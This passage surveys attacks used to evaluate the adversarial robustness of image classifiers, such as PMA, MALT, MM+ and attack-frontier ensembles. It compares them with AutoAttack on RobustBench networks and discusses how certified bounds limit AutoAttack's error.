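Gao and colleagues claim that their MM3 attack achieves "comparable performance" in 3% of AutoAttack's computational time. MM3 left 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points more of the images correctly classified than the standard version of AutoAttack did. The 3% is measured against the older, untargeted version, whose results MM3 comes closer to matching and beats on CIFAR-100. Another of their attacks, MM+, matches the standard version but takes about a quarter of its time.

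*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) reaches nearly the same attack from theory. Adversarial training normally uses the cross-entropy for both sides. That suits the developer, because a low enough value guarantees a correct answer, but not the attacker, because no threshold separates correct answers from wrong ones. The paper therefore gives the two sides different objectives. The developer still minimizes an ordinary loss, but the attacker looks for

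$$\delta^\star \in \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \max_{j \neq y}\ \big( z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta) \big).$$

The resulting attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), runs one search for every class and returns the perturbation with the largest margin. This takes ten searches on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the method again and starts each search from a random point. On CIFAR-10, BETA differs from MM+ mainly in how it takes its steps, so a result close to AutoAttack's is plausible on ordinary adversarially trained networks.

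The probability margin attack (PMA) returns to probabilities and maximizes $p_{\max} - p_y$, where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability of any wrong class. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x (p_{\max} - p_y) = p_y\, \nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\, \nabla_x \log p_{\max}.$$

The term with $-\log p_y$ is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient, which pushes the image away from the correct class without favouring a single alternative. The other term pushes it towards the strongest wrong class, and its weight increases as that class's probability approaches the correct class's. PMA therefore searches broadly at first and focuses more on the strongest wrong class near the decision boundary. It makes one run of 100 steps. The first 25 use only one of the margin's two terms, as in Ma and colleagues' Margin Decomposition attack, and the rest use both.

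In ordinary untargeted PGD, the probability margin gave a lower robust accuracy than the cross-entropy, CW and DLR losses on all 29 RobustBench networks tested. It beat the best of the three by 0.03 to 1.56 points, with the largest gap on ImageNet. Gao and colleagues found unscaled logits better than probabilities, but they attacked every wrong class separately, so they had less to gain from a loss that takes several classes into account.

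Compared with the complete AutoAttack, PMA alone gave a lower robust accuracy on two of the 29 networks, the same on one, and a higher one on 26. The median difference is 0.10 points in AutoAttack's favour, and the largest is 0.37. The results are close even though PMA took only about 3% of AutoAttack's time on one ImageNet network (718 seconds against 22,328).

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* nevertheless says that PMA surpasses AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 networks, but one of these results is the tie. The other two are wins by three images in 10,000 each. One of these wins and the tie also depend on using 25 steps in the first stage. The paper tried 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 steps on six of its networks, including these two, and with any value other than 25, PMA would have given slightly higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack on both,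 making it the weaker attack.

### Different target classes

MALT, by Melamed and colleagues, uses the same loss and Auto-PGD as AutoAttack's APGD-T and changes only the choice of the nine target classes. AutoAttack picks the classes with the highest logits, but a class with a high logit may be hard to reach if its logit responds weakly to changes in the image.

MALT estimates the distance to each class as FAB does under the l2 norm, dividing the gap between that class's logit and the predicted class's by the length of the difference between their gradients. The estimate is exact for a linear classifier. Suppose the predicted class has a logit of 10. A class with a logit of 8 and a gradient difference of length 4 is 0.5 away, while a class with a logit of 5 and a gradient difference of length 20 is 0.25 away. Untargeted FAB recomputes the distances at every step, but MALT computes them once,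 at the original image, for the 100 classes with the highest logits, and attacks the nine closest.

Networks aren't linear, so the estimate is useful only if the gradient changes little on the way to the adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues prove that a version of this condition holds for two-layer networks whose training data lies in a low-dimensional subspace. In real networks, they found that the gradient hardly changed along random directions but changed more along the adversarial directions an attack would follow. The predicted order of the classes was still useful. On two ImageNet images that AutoAttack failed to break, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

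Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack on four CIFAR-100 and five ImageNet networks. MALT gave a lower robust accuracy on eight of the nine networks and tied on the other. Its largest lead was 0.07 percentage points, or seven images in 10,000, and its leads across all nine networks add up to 22 images. They report that MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke. On CIFAR-100, where Auto-PGD's results vary randomly, they counted as gains only the images that MALT broke using a target class outside the nine that AutoAttack tries.

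These results also support AutoAttack, since choosing its nine target classes more carefully barely lowered robust accuracy. When Melamed and colleagues ranked all 999 classes instead of 100 for one ImageNet network, robust accuracy did not change.

### Inner features

LAFEAT, by Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), strengthens PGD by using a network's intermediate layers as well as its final scores. This could help where the last layers hide the gradient. It would not help against a defense like Boytsov and colleagues' front end, because the gradient from an inner layer still has to pass through the front end to reach the image. LAFEAT also requires access to each network's inner layers, while AutoAttack needs only a function that turns images into logits.

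### The results side by side

The table gives each attack's robust accuracy minus AutoAttack's, so a negative number means the new attack is stronger. Compute is given as a share of AutoAttack's running time, except for ACG, where it is a share of the passes through the network. LAFEAT and BETA are missing because the comparison needs figures for the new attack and AutoAttack on the same networks.

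| Attack | Networks | Difference (points) | Cost | In what sense it beats AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACG, five runs | 8 | +0.19 to +2.79 | about 10% | Beats Auto-PGD only |
| ACG in place of APGD-CE | 8 | −0.32 to +0.03 | about the same | In combination, on half the networks |
| MM3 | 4 | +0.44 to +1.79 | 1–3% | None: cheaper but weaker |
| MM+ | 4 | −0.07 to 0 | 18–27% | Equal at less cost |
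| PMA | 29 | −0.03 to +0.37 | about 3% | Nearly equal at far less cost |
| PMA with APGD-T | 29 | −0.15 to −0.02 | about 25% | In combination, on every network |
| MALT | 9 | −0.07 to 0 | 19–30% | Alone, by a few images, and at less cost |

The combination of PMA and APGD-T beat AutoAttack most consistently. It gave a lower robust accuracy on all 29 networks, by a median of 0.05 points. But one of its two attacks, APGD-T, is also one of the four original attacks in AutoAttack.

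None of these gains changes a ranking. The 29 networks form three lists, one for each data set, and the order in each is the same under AutoAttack, PMA, and PMA with APGD-T. MALT also leaves the order of its nine networks unchanged. On adversarially trained networks, a typical gain of 0.05 points is much smaller than most differences between neighbouring entries, and much smaller than the half point by which Wang's shortened test differed from the leaderboard.

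### Where the saved time comes from

MALT is reported to be five times faster than AutoAttack. For an image that survives every attack, Melamed and colleagues count 9,727 passes through the network for AutoAttack and 1,900 for MALT. But two of AutoAttack's attacks, APGD-CE and APGD-T, together need only 2,000 passes, about as many as MALT. Those two found nearly all the adversarial examples in Melis and colleagues' tests on adversarially trained networks.

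Dropping FAB-T and Square Attack from AutoAttack therefore gives most of the speedup that MALT offers. It also gives most of the speedup of MM+, which needs about 1,800 passes, and of PMA with APGD-T, which needs 2,000. A fairer test would compare these attacks with AutoAttack's first two attacks alone. PMA by itself needs only about 200 passes, so dropping the two attacks would not come close to its speed.

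*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* uses PMA, which needs much less computation than AutoAttack, to test five ImageNet networks on a million captioned photographs from the web. The paper estimates that AutoAttack would have taken several months. The photographs have no ImageNet labels, so the test counts how often a network keeps its original prediction under attack. The networks kept their predictions on more than 59% of ImageNet's own test images but on less than 19% of the web photographs. Many of those photographs probably show nothing that belongs to an ImageNet class, and predictions on such images are easy to change. Even so, the drop is hundreds of times larger than the differences between PMA and AutoAttack on the standard test images, which suggests that the choice of images deserves more attention than differences of a few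 hundredths of a point between attacks.

### Have others confirmed the gains?

Every comparison with AutoAttack in the table comes from the new attack's own inventors, but two of the papers tested the same four CIFAR-100 networks, which allows a rough check. The table shows robust accuracies in percent, with AutoAttack's figure from each paper.

| Network | AutoAttack, MALT paper | AutoAttack, PMA paper | MALT | PMA | PMA with APGD-T |
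|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zekai Wang, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67 | 42.68 | 42.66 | 42.83 | 42.63 |
| Cui, WideResNet-28-10 | 39.18 | 39.20 | 39.18 | 39.39 | 39.17 |
| Zekai Wang, WideResNet-28-10 | 38.83 | 38.79 | 38.79 | 38.92 | 38.77 |
| Gowal, WideResNet-70-16 | 36.88 | 36.89 | 36.81 | 37.20 | 36.85 |

AutoAttack's figure differs by one to four images between the two papers, which is as much as MALT's lead on three of the four networks. On the smaller of Zekai Wang's networks, MALT only equals the better AutoAttack figure. The result on Gowal's network is more convincing, because MALT breaks seven more images than AutoAttack there and PMA with APGD-T also breaks a few that AutoAttack missed. The two new methods work differently, but their results never differ by more than 0.04 points. Either both are close to the true robust accuracy or both miss the same adversarial examples, which is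 possible because both rely on APGD-T.

Comparisons among the new attacks are less reliable. The PMA paper reports that PMA clearly beats ACG on seven CIFAR-10 networks, but two rows of its results have identical ACG figures, which looks like a copying error. For one of these networks, by Gowal and colleagues, it gives ACG a robust accuracy of 69.39%, while ACG's own paper implies 66.51% for a single run. PMA's 65.95% is still lower, but by 0.6 points instead of 3.4.

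RobustBench still ranked models by AutoAttack in 2026. Of the attacks in the table, PMA with APGD-T comes closest to meeting the organisers' conditions for a replacement. It uses the same settings for every model, needs less computation than AutoAttack, and gave lower robust accuracy on all 29 networks tested. But those networks all came from the top of the leaderboard, where AutoAttack already works best.

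### Models that hide their gradients

ACG, MM+, BETA, PMA, MALT and LAFEAT all use gradients, so none can replace Square Attack on a model whose gradient is zero or misleading.

In the 2020 results, APGD-T left robust accuracy higher than AutoAttack did on two difficult defenses, by about 14 points on the k-winners-take-all defense and 2.8 points on the network by Wang and Zhang. MALT would probably perform about as well as APGD-T on them, because CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes and both attacks target the same ones in a different order. Both gaps are far larger than any gain MALT made elsewhere.

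PMA is also weak when the correct class holds nearly all the probability, because both terms of its gradient then shrink to zero, as the cross-entropy gradient does. Multiplying a network's logits by 100 would often be enough to make the attack fail. On the network by Atzmon and colleagues, PMA would probably do little better than APGD-CE, although adding APGD-T would help a lot. The minimum-margin attack avoids this vanishing gradient, as the CW loss does.

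Boytsov and colleagues' denoising front end would probably stop any of these attacks, as it stopped AutoAttack's gradient-based ones. An evaluator who ran only one of these single attacks would also lack Square Attack's much lower accuracy figure, and so would have no warning that the defense was weaker than it appeared.

A fast single attack works well for monitoring a network during training, or for comparing many versions of a design whose gradients are known to be reliable. Skipping Square Attack when testing a new defense saves time but removes the part of the test most likely to reveal a problem.

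## How far AutoAttack's figure lies above the true one

The attacks that beat AutoAttack usually lower its figure by less than a tenth of a point. This is weak evidence that the figure is accurate, because attacks that miss the same adversarial examples also agree with one another. Write $R$ for a model's true robust accuracy and $R_{\text{AA}}$ for AutoAttack's figure. Let $R_{\text{all}}$ be the accuracy left after AutoAttack and every other available attack, and $R_{\text{cert}}$ the certified robust accuracy, all for the same images and $\varepsilon$. Then

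$$R_{\text{AA}} - R_{\text{all}} \;\le\; R_{\text{AA}} - R \;\le\; R_{\text{AA}} - R_{\text{cert}}.$$

The middle term is AutoAttack's error. Stronger attacks give a lower bound on this error, and proofs give an upper bound. For example, if AutoAttack measures 50% robust accuracy, more attacks lower this to 48%, and 45% of the images are proved robust, then AutoAttack's figure is between 2 and 5 points too high.

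### The attack frontier

Scionis and colleagues approach the true value from above with a pool of attacks that, like FAB, look for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. If attack $a$ needs a perturbation of size $d_a(x)$ on image $x$, the best result in the pool $\mathcal{A}$ is

$$d^\star(x) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} d_a(x).$$

The attack frontier is the share of images with $d^\star(x) > \varepsilon$, plotted against $\varepsilon$. It applies AutoAttack's worst-case rule at every $\varepsilon$. The true robust accuracy can still be lower than this curve.

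Under the l-infinity norm, the pool contains FMN, PDPGD and APGD-min, a new version of Auto-PGD that shrinks the permitted region after each success and widens it after each failure. Under l2, it also contains PDGD, ALMA and DDN. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries (forward or backward passes through the network). The pool also includes runs aimed at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes and, for most methods, five random restarts. The choice of methods is sensible, since Auto-PGD, PDPGD and DDN were among the few that consistently came close to the best result when Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks on nine networks.

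To measure how close one attack comes to the frontier, Scionis and colleagues use AttackBench's optimality measure, which they call the Attack Optimality Index (AOI). Let $\rho(0)$ be the clean accuracy, and $\bar\rho_a$ and $\bar\rho_{\text{best}}$ the average heights of the attack's curve and the frontier, up to the point where the frontier reaches zero. Rearranging the formula for the index then shows how far the attack's curve lies above the frontier on average:

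$$\bar\rho_a - \bar\rho_{\text{best}} = (1 - \mathrm{AOI})\,\big(\rho(0) - \bar\rho_{\text{best}}\big).$$

For a model with 90% clean accuracy and a frontier that averages 40%, an index of 99% means that the attack's curve is on average half a percentage point above the frontier. The index compares an attack only with the pool, so an attack that scores 100% may still miss some adversarial examples.

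Running the whole pool takes too long for routine use, so Scionis and colleagues built smaller ensembles with a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average index most per added query. They recorded the result at budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They used 17 models to build the ensembles and 13 others to test them, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. The average index on the 13 test models was within 0.4 points of the average on the other 17, so the ensembles are not closely fitted to the models used to build them.

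The table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack on the held-out models. A negative difference means that the largest ensemble gives a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack at the standard $\varepsilon$.

| Norm | Average index, AutoAttack (%) | Average index, ensemble (%) | Average difference in robust accuracy (points) | Models on which the ensemble is at least as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
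| l-infinity | 99.2 | 99.6 | +0.2 | 5 of 13 |
| l2 | 97.1 | 99.6 | −1.5 | 13 of 13 |
| l1 | 97.8 | 98.9 | −0.6 | 10 of 13 |

Under l-infinity, the ensemble has the better index, but AutoAttack gives the lower robust accuracy. One reason for the disagreement is that the ensemble targets the whole curve, while AutoAttack targets a single $\varepsilon$. The index for AutoAttack is also approximate, because Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of $\varepsilon$ and joined the results with straight lines. Where the real curve dips below these lines, the index makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. The comparison at the standard $\varepsilon$ is the better guide to the error in a published figure.

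Across all 30 models, the ensemble's robust accuracy under l-infinity was never more than 0.5 points below AutoAttack's, though running the two together might lower some figures further.

On images that survive all of AutoAttack's attacks, the two use similar amounts of computation. On images that AutoAttack breaks early, the ensemble uses far more, because it keeps searching for a smaller perturbation.

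### Why the l2 figures are looser

The largest gap on a held-out model is under l2, on the ImageNet network by Rodríguez-Muñoz. AutoAttack left 20.3% of the images correctly classified, and the ensemble left 15.5%. At least 48 of the 203 images still correctly classified after AutoAttack therefore have an adversarial example within the l2 limit of 3. The smallest ensemble, with 4,000 queries, already lowered the figure to 16.8%.

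None of the 13 held-out models had l2 training. The table groups all 30 models by the norm used in training to show how much that norm affects the gap, which is AutoAttack's l2 figure minus the 12,000-query ensemble's.

| Models attacked under l2 | Number | Average gap (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained for l2 | 4 | 0.0 | −0.1 to 0 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for l-infinity | 12 | 0.7 | 0 to 1.5 |
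| CIFAR-10, trained for l0, l1 or several norms | 4 | 0.0 | 0 |
| ImageNet, trained for l-infinity | 10 | 2.2 | 0.4 to 4.8 |

On models trained for l2, the ensemble found almost nothing that AutoAttack had missed, even though all four of these models were among the 17 used to build the ensemble. The average of 1.5 points therefore has little bearing on the CIFAR-10 l2 leaderboard, to the extent that its entries were trained for l2. It matters more to someone who takes a model from an l-infinity leaderboard and tests it under l2. The cause is less certain for ImageNet, because the collection has no ImageNet model trained for l2 for comparison.

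A mismatch between training and attack could plausibly make the search harder. An l2 perturbation of length 3, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet image, changes each by about 2/255, which is within the standard l-infinity limit of 4/255 for ImageNet. To do more damage, an attack has to concentrate its changes on fewer numbers and take them well beyond that limit. The network was not trained on such images, so the loss may be more irregular there and the choice of attack may matter more.

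The difference also depends partly on which attacks are in the pool. Under l2, about three quarters of the 12,000 queries go to PDGD and ALMA, which work differently from AutoAttack's attacks. Under l-infinity, five eighths go to APGD-min, a close relative of AutoAttack's strongest component, so the close agreement there comes partly from comparing Auto-PGD with a variant of itself.

Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool of gradient-based attacks cannot faithfully evaluate defenses that obscure gradients or contain non-differentiable parts. On the k-winners-take-all defense, where the gradient-free Square Attack caused most of the drop in accuracy, the frontier computed from their pool would probably lie above AutoAttack's figure.

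### How a proof works

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is one of the simplest ways to certify an image. It starts with the range each pixel value can take, then computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct class's lead over every other class is above zero, no permitted perturbation can change the decision.

IBP's ranges are often too wide. Suppose two neurons, $a$ and $b$, both equal an input $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and the correct class leads by $2a - b - 0.3$. Because $a$ and $b$ are equal, the lead is $x - 0.3$, which is at least 0.1, so the image is robust. IBP cannot prove this because it treats the neurons as if they varied independently. It combines the minimum of $a$ with the maximum of $b$ and gets a lead of $0.8 - 0.6 - 0.3 = -0.1$.

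Complete verifiers avoid such failures by splitting the problem into cases. In the common ReLU network, each neuron either passes its value on or outputs zero. Once a case fixes this choice for every neuron, the network is linear and its bounds are easy to compute exactly. But 30 undecided neurons can produce about a billion cases. Verifiers skip many of them by using approximate bounds, but the running time can still grow exponentially.

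Lipschitz networks are designed to make the proof easy. In a network that is 1-Lipschitz under the l-infinity norm, changing each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$ changes each logit by at most $\varepsilon$. If the correct class leads by more than $2\varepsilon$, a single forward pass is enough to certify the image.

### An MNIST network with little room for error

The network by Zhang and colleagues in the 2020 re-evaluation was trained with CROWN-IBP, a certified training method described in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). The method starts training with tighter but slower bounds and gradually moves to IBP. AutoAttack's error for this network is at most 0.64 points if the certified and attacked figures refer to the same 10,000 images at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. In that case, at most 64 images are undecided.

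The CROWN-IBP paper's own results give a similarly narrow range. Its best-certified MNIST network at this $\varepsilon$ has 92.98% certified accuracy and 93.95% accuracy under 200-step PGD, a difference of 0.97 points.

A certified figure can also prove that one network is more robust than others. The other eight MNIST networks in Croce and Hein's table have robust accuracies of at most 92.83% under AutoAttack, and a better attack could only lower those figures. No attack can bring the network by Zhang and colleagues below its certified 93.32%, so on the same condition, it is provably the most robust of the nine.

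### Certified and attacked accuracy in 2026

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report the latest figures for both bounds on the same networks in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. (Matteo Melis is not the Melis who tested AutoAttack's components.) Their method, AD-CERT, starts with an adversarially trained teacher network, then trains a student of the same design to match the teacher's outputs under attack while keeping the IBP bounds tight. They ran AutoAttack on both networks and tried to certify them with α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier. All figures are percentages except the undecided share, which is in points. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

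| Data set and ε | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified | Undecided | Teacher, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.55 | 98.53 | 0.02 | 98.97 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.64 | 93.98 | 0.66 | 93.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.39 | 65.08 | 3.31 | 72.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.69 | 35.84 | 0.85 | 41.99 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 31.14 | 28.19 | 2.95 | 33.16 |

AutoAttack's error on the students is at most 3.31 points, and at most 0.85 points even for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Some of the undecided images are robust, but the verifier found no proof, so the real error may be much smaller.

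Matteo Melis and colleagues report a certified accuracy of about zero for the teachers. In all five settings, the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. Zero out of ten is compatible with a true share of up to about 26% of images that the verifier could certify within that limit. Running out of time also doesn't show that an image is vulnerable. For the CIFAR-10 teacher at 8/255, the true robust accuracy could in principle be anywhere from near zero to 41.99%.

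The MNIST student at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ is provably more robust than its teacher, because its certified accuracy is higher than the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher looks more robust, but this is unproven. The student could be more robust only if the teacher's true robust accuracy were more than 5 points below AutoAttack's figure.

The undecided share depends on the training method as well as the data. With the same teacher and verifier at 2/255, a network trained with CC-DIST, another distillation method, had 69.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 59.80% certified accuracy. That leaves about 10 points undecided, compared with about 3 for AD-CERT. A weaker proof is the likelier explanation for most of the difference. When Matteo Melis and colleagues gave IBP less and less weight in training on TinyImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack kept rising while certified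 accuracy eventually collapsed.

The highest certified accuracy in their comparison for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 40.39%, from SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also describes Lipschitz methods as the clear leaders in this setting. The most robust network on the leaderboard has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The gap of about 35 points shows how much measured robustness a developer currently gives up to get a proof. It does not measure AutoAttack's error, because the two figures come from different networks.

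More training data narrows this difference slowly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of Lipschitz networks, reports that artificially generated images have raised certified accuracy by up to 8 points, and that one set of CIFAR-10 measurements showed a gain of about 5% for each doubling of the training set. The survey suggests that such gains are unlikely to continue indefinitely.

### Where the figure is tight, loose or unknown

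AutoAttack's figure is provably less than a point above the true one for the certified MNIST networks and for the AD-CERT student on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It is also close to the true one for any network that AutoAttack breaks almost completely.

AutoAttack's figure is at least 11 points too high for k-winners-take-all and at least 17 points too high for the networks with a gradient-masking front end. Masked gradients are not the only cause, since several ImageNet models with ordinary l-infinity training have l2 figures that are 3 to 5 points too high.

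Nobody knows the size of the error for adversarially trained networks tested under their own norm, which include most leaderboard entries. Different attacks give figures within about half a point of each other, which makes a large error unlikely but does not rule it out. The certified networks provide some further evidence that the error is small, because AutoAttack missed little on them. However, their training keeps the bounds on their outputs tight, which may also make them easier to attack reliably. Exact verification could measure the error, but it failed on teacher networks with only seven layers, and the leading networks on RobustBench are far larger.
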